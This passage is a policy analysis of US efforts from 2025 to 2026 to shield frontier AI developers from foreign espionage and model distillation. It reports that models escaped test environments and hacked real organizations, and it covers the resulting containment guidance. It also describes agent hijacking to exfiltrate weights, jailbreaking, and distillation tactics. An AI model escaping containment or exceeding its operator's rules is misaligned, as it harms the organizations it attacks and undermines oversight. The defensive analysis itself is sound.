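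Officials said very little publicly about NSM-25 over the following year. The White House does not appear to have published the national security adviser's recommendations or explained why it had not revoked the memorandum. There also appears to be no public record that ODNI finished the list of critical nodes, or that agencies sent the president the progress reports due starting in July 2025.

On 30 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were drafting a replacement for NSM-25. The draft had been "in the works for months", according to the version ThePrint published as *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). This is good evidence that the White House regarded NSM-25 as still in force, because officials were unlikely to spend months replacing it otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that anyone was using the section on spying. The provisions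 Bloomberg's sources described covered using several AI suppliers, respecting the military chain of command, and preventing unauthorized surveillance, and none dealt with foreign theft.

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, more than 19 months after Biden signed NSM-25. The White House text rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework on how national security agencies use AI. The White House justified this in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) by saying that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint has much to do with Biden's measures against foreign spying.

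Two former defense officials thought the change was smaller than the White House suggested. Michael Horowitz, who had helped write Biden's policies, saw more continuity than change, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see "a dramatic break". However, both were mainly discussing how the military tests and controls its own AI, so their comments are little evidence of whether agencies had kept up the counterintelligence work.

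### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute outlived Executive Order 14110 because it operated under longstanding Commerce Department powers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The institute's staff could continue working until Trump directed the department to change course, though the group expected intense scrutiny. The institute's first director left after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

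Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Despite that criticism, Lutnick left the contact role Biden had given the institute almost unchanged. He made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and added joint research on using and securing commercial AI.

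The risks it would study changed more. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons, as Biden had, but left out the danger of AI systems acting on their own and Biden's references to discrimination and civil rights. He instead emphasized foreign AI, including whether models from rival countries contained hidden back doors.

Lutnick did not mention NSM-25 in his announcement, although the memorandum was still in force and assigned the contact role to the AI Safety Institute by name. Commerce may have treated the new office as the old one, but officials working closely from the memorandum would probably have explained how the change fitted with it.

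In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change, said that the core mission would continue and credited support from both parties. Seven months later, the House Science Committee's briefing for Congress, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), still put contact with industry first among CAISI's tasks.

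This continuity offered less protection against spies than it might suggest. Neither Biden nor Lutnick asked the office to warn developers about foreign intelligence services. The closest it came to that task was helping to write guidelines on making AI systems more secure. Its early testing agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Congressional Research Service noted that they left out other frontier developers.

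CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. In the spring of 2026 the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, after a very short time in charge. At the end of April it chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, according to Fortune. Frequent changes of leadership are a particular problem for CAISI because companies are supposed to know and trust it.

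NSPM-11 weakened CAISI's position further. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary or mention CAISI in it. He gave the work of helping companies secure their AI to the Pentagon, the Energy Department, ODNI and the National Security Agency. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen describes a broader shift of testing from NIST to the national security agencies. With NSM-25 gone, CAISI's role as industry's contact depended mainly on Lutnick's announcement, which a commerce secretary could change without a new presidential directive.

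### Whether protection lapsed

Protection arguably lapsed for at least a year. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Trump issued no public order of his own directing agencies to protect frontier developers from foreign spies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with developers against hackers and insider threats, as Akin's summary shows, but agencies had no duty to follow it.

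The wording in June 2026 also suggests that little was in place. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which could include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. The White House advertised these partnerships as "new", which would be an odd word if the intelligence agencies had been doing this routinely under NSM-25. But White House fact sheets are promotional, and Biden's had exaggerated what NSM-25 required.

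Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which Trump first dismantled Biden's rules, then promoted AI infrastructure and research, and only in 2026 gave the security agencies a more direct role. This account is mostly about the government's control over AI suppliers, so it is only indirect evidence of a gap in protection.

However, agencies did not need NSM-25 to protect companies. The FBI could investigate trade secret theft under existing law, and Trump's January orders left agencies' legal powers intact. Prosecutors also continued their case against Linwei Ding, adding the espionage charges after Trump took office.

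Protecting American AI also remained stated policy. In a speech in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised to safeguard American AI and chip technologies "from theft and misuse", according to the law firm Steptoe. Trump had asked the secretaries of state and commerce to recommend ways to maintain the country's technological edge. These statements make it unlikely that anyone decided to abandon the goal, but they do not show what agencies did to pursue it.

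The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that agencies had made some progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. The plan covered subjects from energy to exports, so the overall figure does not show what agencies did about espionage.

The evidence for continuity is strongest for work that agencies were already doing, such as criminal investigations and voluntary testing, and weakest for the review of intelligence priorities and the work on critical nodes, which Biden had added in NSM-25. ODNI could have done both in secret, but the White House had put the memorandum under review just as the work fell due, and no senior official publicly asked for the results. These tasks seem more likely to have slowed or stopped than to have finished on schedule.

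The difference may have been small for a frontier developer. In late 2025 it could still report a suspected theft to the FBI or ask CAISI to test a model. If a foreign service was trying to recruit one of its engineers, the developer depended on an agency noticing and choosing to warn it, as it had under Biden.

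## The July 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, while NSM-25 was still in force but under review. Most of the plan's 28 pages are about helping the American AI industry grow through lighter regulation, faster data center construction and more exports. Only one short passage, with a single recommendation, deals with protecting developers from spies. Other parts cover AI security more broadly, and some of that work could help developers indirectly.

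### One sentence on espionage

Under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, calls it "essential" for the government to address security risks to American AI companies and their talent, intellectual property and systems. It recommends that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community work with leading AI developers to help companies protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

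The mention of insiders is useful because, although Biden's NSM-25 listed them among the methods of espionage, none of the tasks in its section on foreign spying dealt with them specifically. The plan's word "others" could cover almost anything, even distillation, which it does not mention.

The sentence sets no deadline and names no single lead agency. It puts three bodies in charge, along with an unspecified part of the intelligence community, so each could reasonably wait for the others to start. It does not mention the FBI by name. The White House was more precise elsewhere. For example, it put Homeland Security in charge of a new center for sharing threat information.

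The sentence also does not mention funding. An action plan cannot appropriate funds, but it can point agencies to funds they already have, as this plan does for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The most serious gap is probably that the plan sets no security standard for frontier developers' model weights. The White House wrote in a separate passage that data centers for military and intelligence use must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and a foreign intelligence service might attack a frontier developer with the same skill. Without a standard, it is hard to judge whether the collaboration has worked, and an agency could say that it had followed the recommendation after one meeting with one company.

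President Trump could have made the recommendation binding through an executive order, but none of the three he signed alongside the plan was about protecting AI developers from spies. They covered ideological bias in the government's AI, permits for data centers, and AI exports, according to *America's AI Action Plan*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

The plan's main recommendation on intelligence collection also has a different target. It calls for agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. This would help officials learn how advanced a Chinese laboratory was, and might occasionally reveal that it was using stolen code, but would not necessarily lead anyone to look for the people trying to steal that code. The body of the plan also does not mention NSM-25, although ODNI's list of critical nodes,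 due three months earlier, would have been an obvious place to start.

### Help for developers after the plan

There is little public evidence that the three lead bodies set up a joint effort against espionage in the months after the plan. The closest publication on insiders was general guidance from CISA. It was issued on 28 January 2026 and covered assembling teams from several disciplines to manage insider threats, according to PubKGroup's news digest *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. A developer could use such a team to connect, for example, a manager's concern about an engineer with a record of unusual downloads. But like the unclassified guidance that Biden had requested in NSM-25, it was no substitute for a specific warning.

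CAISI had the most regular contact with developers. The White House recommended that CAISI lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI could build on the 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Like the tests under NSM-25, these tests measure what a model can do, not how well its developer protects the weights. An agreement can still help because company and government staff get to know each other, which makes it easier to pass on a warning if another agency has one.

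The plan's espionage recommendation did not become an order until June 2026, more than ten months later, when NSPM-11 ordered partnerships with companies. Those partnerships did not include CAISI.

### The linked security recommendations

Most of the plan's other security recommendations call for a more specific product, such as a center, a standard or a guide, but few of them mainly benefit frontier developers.

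| Recommendation | Who should act | Whom it would mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a center for sharing information on AI threats | Homeland Security leads, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| Issue guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | Private companies in general |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council staff and NIST | Military and intelligence agencies |
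| Keep adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | Nobody named | Data centers and their power and telecommunications |
| Promote secure design | Defense Department for its own frameworks; ODNI for an intelligence community standard | Agencies that use AI |
| Prepare for AI incidents | NIST, including CAISI, for standards; nobody named for revising CISA's playbooks | Agencies and companies |

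The data center standards could help developers most. If the Pentagon and intelligence agencies decide which measures would stop a capable foreign government, a company can use the same measures to protect its own model weights. The standards might specify who may enter a server room, how to check new equipment, and how to prevent a single employee from copying a large file. A company would have to weigh the added security against slower research, because measures designed for classified work can slow down researchers who run hundreds of experiments a week. The White House told agencies to write the standards with industry, which should help, but did not tell them to share any classified parts with companies that have no government contract.

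The White House recommended that the "domestic AI computing stack" use American products. It also wanted the energy and telecommunications systems behind AI development to be free of hardware and software from foreign adversaries. A hidden back door in a data center's network equipment could give a spy access without an employee's help. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* welcomed this part of the plan but overstated it by saying that it prohibits such technology. The plan itself prohibits nothing, and an agency with legal power over these purchases would have to issue a rule or block particular deals. The plan also doesn't define how far the recommendation extends. A data center with American-designed chips may contain power supplies, cooling controls and cables from dozens of suppliers, and checking all of them is much harder than checking the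 chips.

"Secure by design" means building protections into a product from the start instead of adding them after an attack. The White House applied the idea mainly to AI that the government relies on. It recommended that the Defense Department continue refining its guides on responsible and generative AI. It also recommended that ODNI publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is reliable and secure. The guides and the standard could affect developers that sell to these agencies, but they would not require a developer to protect an unreleased model.

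It is unclear how far agencies had carried out these three sets of recommendations by December 2026. Much of the work would take place inside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which can adopt a standard without announcing it. The records on the information-sharing center and incident response are better.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House recommended creating an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, called the AI-ISAC. An ISAC collects threat reports from its members and passes useful details to the rest. Industries such as finance, water and health care already have them. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described the AI-ISAC as the first for a technology rather than a sector.

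If an attacker broke into a developer's server through a flaw in a popular program for running AI models, the developer could send the AI-ISAC the attacker's internet address and a description of the flaw without publicly admitting the break-in. The center's analysts might recognize the address from a bank's report and warn every member that runs the program. Another developer could then fix the flaw before the attacker reached it. With intelligence agencies involved, the government could add information that no company has, such as which foreign intelligence service controls the address.

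The White House wanted the center to share threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so the center's main audience would have been organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and power companies. Developers would have been important members, but the recommendation does not mention the theft of their models.

Six months after the plan, the AI information-sharing center did not exist. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said at an industry conference that the administration wanted to get its relationship with AI companies right so that they would not create a separate group later. He told reporters that officials were considering several options in a "pre-decisional memo", but he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also said the government did not want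 to duplicate private groups' existing work.

That worry was reasonable, since a company may not want to report the same attack to three organizations, but it is a weaker explanation for having no launch date after half a year. The delay may also have reflected CISA's wider difficulties. The agency had lost many staff and was rebuilding the legal framework for its meetings with infrastructure companies. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency established a new set of councils for this purpose in July 2026. The councils cover critical infrastructure in general and are not a substitute for a center on AI.

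By then, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 had called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* pointed out that this proposal mirrored the AI-ISAC. Both would have companies and the government share vulnerability reports. But a clearinghouse for software flaws would be poorly suited to warnings that a foreign service is recruiting a developer's staff, or that hackers are probing the servers that hold its model weights.

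The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched by December 2026, and the administration does not seem to have announced that the clearinghouse had replaced it. The clearinghouse therefore seems to have absorbed part of the recommendation, with the rest unfinished.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center" where the government and frontier developers could routinely share sensitive information. The paper focuses mainly on people misusing models to build weapons, but efforts against espionage face the same obstacle, which is that the most useful knowledge about foreign actors is highly classified. It lists similar proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, CSET and CNAS. That outside experts were still making so many of these proposals a year after the plan suggests that its recommendation had not yet produced a working channel for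 sharing such information.

In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a more formal solution, calling on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. ARI (2026) argued that no single company could defend against weaknesses that cut across companies and infrastructure. Its definition of the sector included model weights, chips and data centers. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said that designation puts an industry in a special category for federal help. The benefits can include free cybersecurity software, help after an attack and threat intelligence tailored to the company in real time.

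This would give developers a stronger claim on the government's attention than membership of an ISAC. The group wanted CISA to lead because it already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors and has experience with problems that affect multiple industries. Hayden expected agencies to fight over the role. That prediction looked sensible by November, when *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the president's new AI task force.

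### Incident response and the October 2026 guidance

An AI incident can be an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of its weights, or harm caused by the system itself. The White House recommended that NIST work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI standards and technical tools in the work of response teams, including the "fly-away kits" of portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. It also recommended revising CISA's playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that agencies follow after a break-in, so that security chiefs would consult CAISI and their own AI and privacy officials.

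NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published its findings in a bulletin on 2 November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cites the Action Plan as the motivation. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI since September 2026.) The findings cover attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. More than fifteen months after the plan, NIST had not yet updated its main guide on responding to cyber incidents. It listed that update as future work, along with possible new resources for model developers.

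Practical advice came sooner on a more urgent problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and CISA responded with joint guidance, which used the new names of the first two offices.

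NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organization ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitoring tools |
| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting |
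| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

The guidance is about AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on their own. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. This definition largely excludes foreign espionage. The agencies count an agent's action as instructed if it results from instructions a spy hid in a document or from a back door someone deliberately planted in the model. Either case could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which older guidance covers.

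Even so, several of the technical controls would make theft harder. The agencies advise companies to give agents only the access they need, route necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and block connections that are not on an approved list. They say channels for "creating copies of SI model weights" need particular attention. For example, if a developer lets a coding agent read the folder that holds its newest weights and connect freely to the internet, a spy who takes over the agent could tell it to upload the files. Removing the agent's access to that folder and limiting its connections to three approved addresses would force the spy to find another way to get the weights, and the blocked upload may set off an alarm.

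These controls would protect less against a human insider. An engineer who works with model weights needs access to them, and the technical practices mainly limit the agent rather than the engineer. They would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding from copying text into a notes application. The company would also need to watch for unusual behavior by its employees, which raises questions of privacy and trust that do not arise with software.

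The reporting stage has companies notify the government when their own agents misbehave. It does not require the National Security Agency to warn companies about spies in return.

Johnson called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where companies test models. It is also the most concrete product connected with the plan's recommendation on incident response, although the summer's escapes directly prompted it. The agencies designed it to prevent models from escaping, and any protection it offers against espionage is mostly a side effect.

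### Voluntary help and its critics

The October guidance shows one advantage of a voluntary approach. The agencies published it within weeks of the summer's incidents, while Commerce never finished its rule on foreign cloud customers. The agencies also expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they can revise a guide more easily than a regulation.

Trust is another argument for collaboration between the government and AI companies. A company that expects punishment has a reason to hide a break-in, or at least to let its lawyers delay reporting it. Hersman described how badly trust had suffered by July 2026, after the government made Anthropic take down two of its models for more than two weeks over a disputed security weakness. She called for "more bridges — not higher walls" between the two sides. Companies also know their own systems best. An official can recommend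 limits on access to model weights, but only the developer's engineers know which programs those limits would break.

This approach is weak because the companies with the poorest security can ignore it. A careful developer may spend time and money on protections that a careless rival skips. If the rival's model is almost as good, spies can steal that one instead. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice presented ARI's case against relying solely on voluntary corporate measures. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds took a similar view of AI safety more generally. In October 2026 they urged the administration to mandate federal standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

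The arguments for letting companies choose whether to participate don't justify making the work optional for agencies too. Trump could have ordered the Pentagon and Homeland Security to offer every frontier developer a security briefing within 90 days, which each company could decline. The order would have required nothing of companies, and outsiders could have asked in October 2025 whether the briefings had taken place. Biden had already set firm deadlines for agencies in NSM-25 while keeping participation voluntary for companies, and Trump did the same in NSPM-11.

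The White House had named a product and a lead department for the AI-ISAC, so reporters knew whom to question in February 2026 and could establish that the center was late. The espionage sentence was too vague for them to check in the same way. But the added precision did not get the center built, and a deadline might not have either. On the day the plan was released, Cybersecurity Dive already doubted that agencies weakened by job cuts could carry it out.

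R Street was more optimistic and praised the White House for making cybersecurity a foundation of its AI policy, but it also thought that success would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". The White House had not assigned anyone to check whether the recommendation on espionage was carried out.

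## The April 2026 White House memo on copying models through their outputs

On 23 April 2026, nine months after the AI Action Plan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The memo, NSTM-4, dealt with distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo's measures as the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints about the practice.

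### How distillation works

Suppose a company has a language model that writes mediocre code. The company sends 100,000 programming problems to a better model, saves the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. If the better model writes out its reasoning, the company can train the weaker model to imitate the steps as well as the results. The company can also have the better model grade the weaker model's attempts or invent new tasks for the weaker model to practice on.

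Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models for customers on the outputs of their own larger models. The copying that US officials call adversarial usually relies on accounts opened under false identities.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief all of its abilities, whereas a company that distills a model gets only answers to the questions it asked, and must already have a capable model to train on them. Distilled copies therefore tend to fall short of the original. Kratsios accepted this in the memo, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, but warned that they could perform comparably on select benchmarks at a lower cost.

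The amount of text is small for AI training. If 16 million exchanges average 2,000 tokens each, they contain 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 20 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. The copier still has to pay for most of the training, but good worked examples of difficult tasks are expensive to produce, and another company's model can supply them cheaply.

Distillation is unlikely to copy a model's safeguards. A model trained on another model's answers to coding questions learns to code, but it doesn't learn when the original would have refused to help a hacker. Kratsios also complained that distillation let foreign companies undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a concern much less clearly related to national security.

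Distillation doesn't require a break-in or a disloyal employee, so even if a developer guarded its weights perfectly, others could still copy its model's abilities through the service it sells.

### What the companies had reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said in February 2026 that they had been targets. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models had attracted worldwide attention a year earlier. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

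Anthropic published the most detail. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
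| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach. An AI developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of nearly identical prompts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

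Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with "high confidence" from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

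This is fairly strong evidence that the campaigns took place, though Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it competes with these laboratories and supports tighter chip export controls. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained its V3 model on web material and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models, but that statement does not address Claude.

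By July, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. That campaign would have been larger than the other three combined.

### Four promises and their legal weight

In NSTM-4, Kratsios made four promises on behalf of the administration. The table shows what had publicly come of each by early December 2026.

| Promise | Public result |
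|---|---|
| Tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including the tactics and the actors | A joint advisory from three agencies on 8 September |
| Enable companies to coordinate better against such campaigns | The same advisory urged companies to share what they find |
| Develop best practices with industry for spotting and stopping distillation | Recommendations in the advisory |
| "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable | Diplomatic warnings and threats; no known penalty for distillation |

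NSTM-4 is a policy memorandum, according to The Next Web, and not an executive order, because Kratsios signed it rather than the president. None of its four promises comes with a deadline, a named agency responsible for it, or a penalty. The last is particularly weak because officials could keep it by holding a meeting. Kratsios advises the president and cannot give orders to the FBI or the Treasury, so their response depended on their own priorities and on how much the president seemed to care.

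The memo disappointed people who wanted a tougher policy. Uren thought the promised actions were reasonable and would make some difference, but compared them to the ineffective measures the United States used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He most regretted that Kratsios had said nothing about restricting chip exports, and suspected that the White House did not want to upset President Trump's planned meeting with President Xi Jinping in May. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, also called for measures linking distillation to chip access and for specific ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

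That link makes sense because a laboratory needs advanced chips to train a model on the answers it has collected. Limiting its chips therefore also limits what it gains from distillation.

### From diplomatic warnings to a public advisory

The State Department acted first, sending a cable on 24 April, the day after the memo, that told American diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with their host governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said one purpose was to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The department also sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already dismissed the White House's accusations as baseless. In June, Trump included protection against distillation in NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

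On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3. He said the company had used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and had trained its models on advanced Nvidia servers, either newly acquired or reached through Thailand. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account.

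The memo's main result came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations", software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one, and premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared among teams.

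The agencies recommended that developers look for accounts that reach their usage limits immediately or use far more than a normal subscriber, and that they share their findings with cloud companies and resellers. They also advised developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This could work well against a laboratory that can't check millions of answers. But if a developer mistook an honest paying customer for a distiller, that customer would get worse answers and might never find out.

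The advisory is better evidence that agencies followed through than anything they published under the AI Action Plan's sentence on espionage. It names companies, describes their methods and sets out what developers should do. But much of it may repeat what developers had told the government, and it is unclear whether agencies also warned them privately.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of the dozen, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the two releases would still fall outside the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt.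 These problems make it harder to trust the rest of the list, but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic had supported with much more specific evidence.

Companies continued to build their own defenses. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a way to extract the model's reasoning. Rivals found it harder to cooperate, partly because their lawyers worried about antitrust law.

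The government does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation, despite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat in July. In late November the Commerce Department added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centers. The rule does part of what Uren wanted, but it applies whether or not the customer distills anyone's model.

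### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress began work on a stronger response shortly before the memo. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later.

As introduced, the bill would add the deadlines and named officials that NSTM-4 lacks. The secretary of state would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and who had sold them access. The State Department would publish the attackers' names. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress, publish advice for developers and hold a vote with other agencies on adding companies to the Entity List. Commerce would also set up a confidential channel for developers to report attacks. The president could freeze the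 attackers' property but would not have to.

The required vote covers only companies that agencies catch after the initial 180-day assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, agencies would have 30 days to find new attacks before the deadline for the vote. A laboratory that distilled Claude in 2025 and then stopped could appear on the public list without facing the vote, though Commerce could still use its existing powers against it. This limit might be a sensible incentive for laboratories to stop.

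The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill, arguing that it closes a loophole that lets Chinese companies avoid chip export controls by distilling American models instead of training their own. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favors leaving sanctions optional, so that the president can offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops distilling. It also acknowledges that listing a Chinese laboratory would require American cloud companies to screen their customers, and that freezing the laboratory's property could cause legal trouble for American firms that have built products on its open models.

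The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. It could also pass as part of the annual defense bill. In October, two other House members proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among open-source developers.

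### Whether distillation is espionage

Kratsios wrote about campaigns that used proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The people behind these campaigns used a service that was open to the public but that they were not allowed to use. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), published the day NSTM-4 appeared, instead reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks.

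Distillation resembles espionage in that the laboratories hid who they were, used middlemen and sought abilities that American companies had spent heavily to develop. But commercial companies ran the known campaigns to improve their own products. The agencies have publicly claimed at most that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, not that it ordered them. Prosecutors could not sustain economic espionage charges even against Linwei Ding, who had copied confidential files. A case based on answers that a developer had sent to a customer would probably be even harder to prove.

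Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning come closer to stealing a secret, because developers withhold that reasoning. Fraud and breach of contract are more accurate descriptions of other copying through outputs. Intelligence agencies can still help, because they may be able to identify who controls a network of resellers when a developer sees only false names.

### The objections and China's response

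The agencies say in the advisory that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, which partly supports the objection that the laboratories paid for what they took. But a subscription for one person costs far less than a whole team's use would, and the developers never offered to sell these customers material for training a rival.

A related objection is that breaking a website's terms is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, but part of the Model Theft Act counts it as an attack if the terms specifically prohibit using a model's answers to train another model. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on criticism of the bill, points out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a developer could alter who risks federal sanctions by editing a web page. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" also includes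 any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they live, so a researcher in London who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, against its terms, could qualify.

The report suggests listing a company only if it committed both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence against each listed company. Both changes would improve the bill. It would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, and publishing the evidence would make the government rely less on accusations by the targets' competitors. Relying on lawsuits alone is unrealistic because an American company would struggle to collect damages from a laboratory in Beijing.

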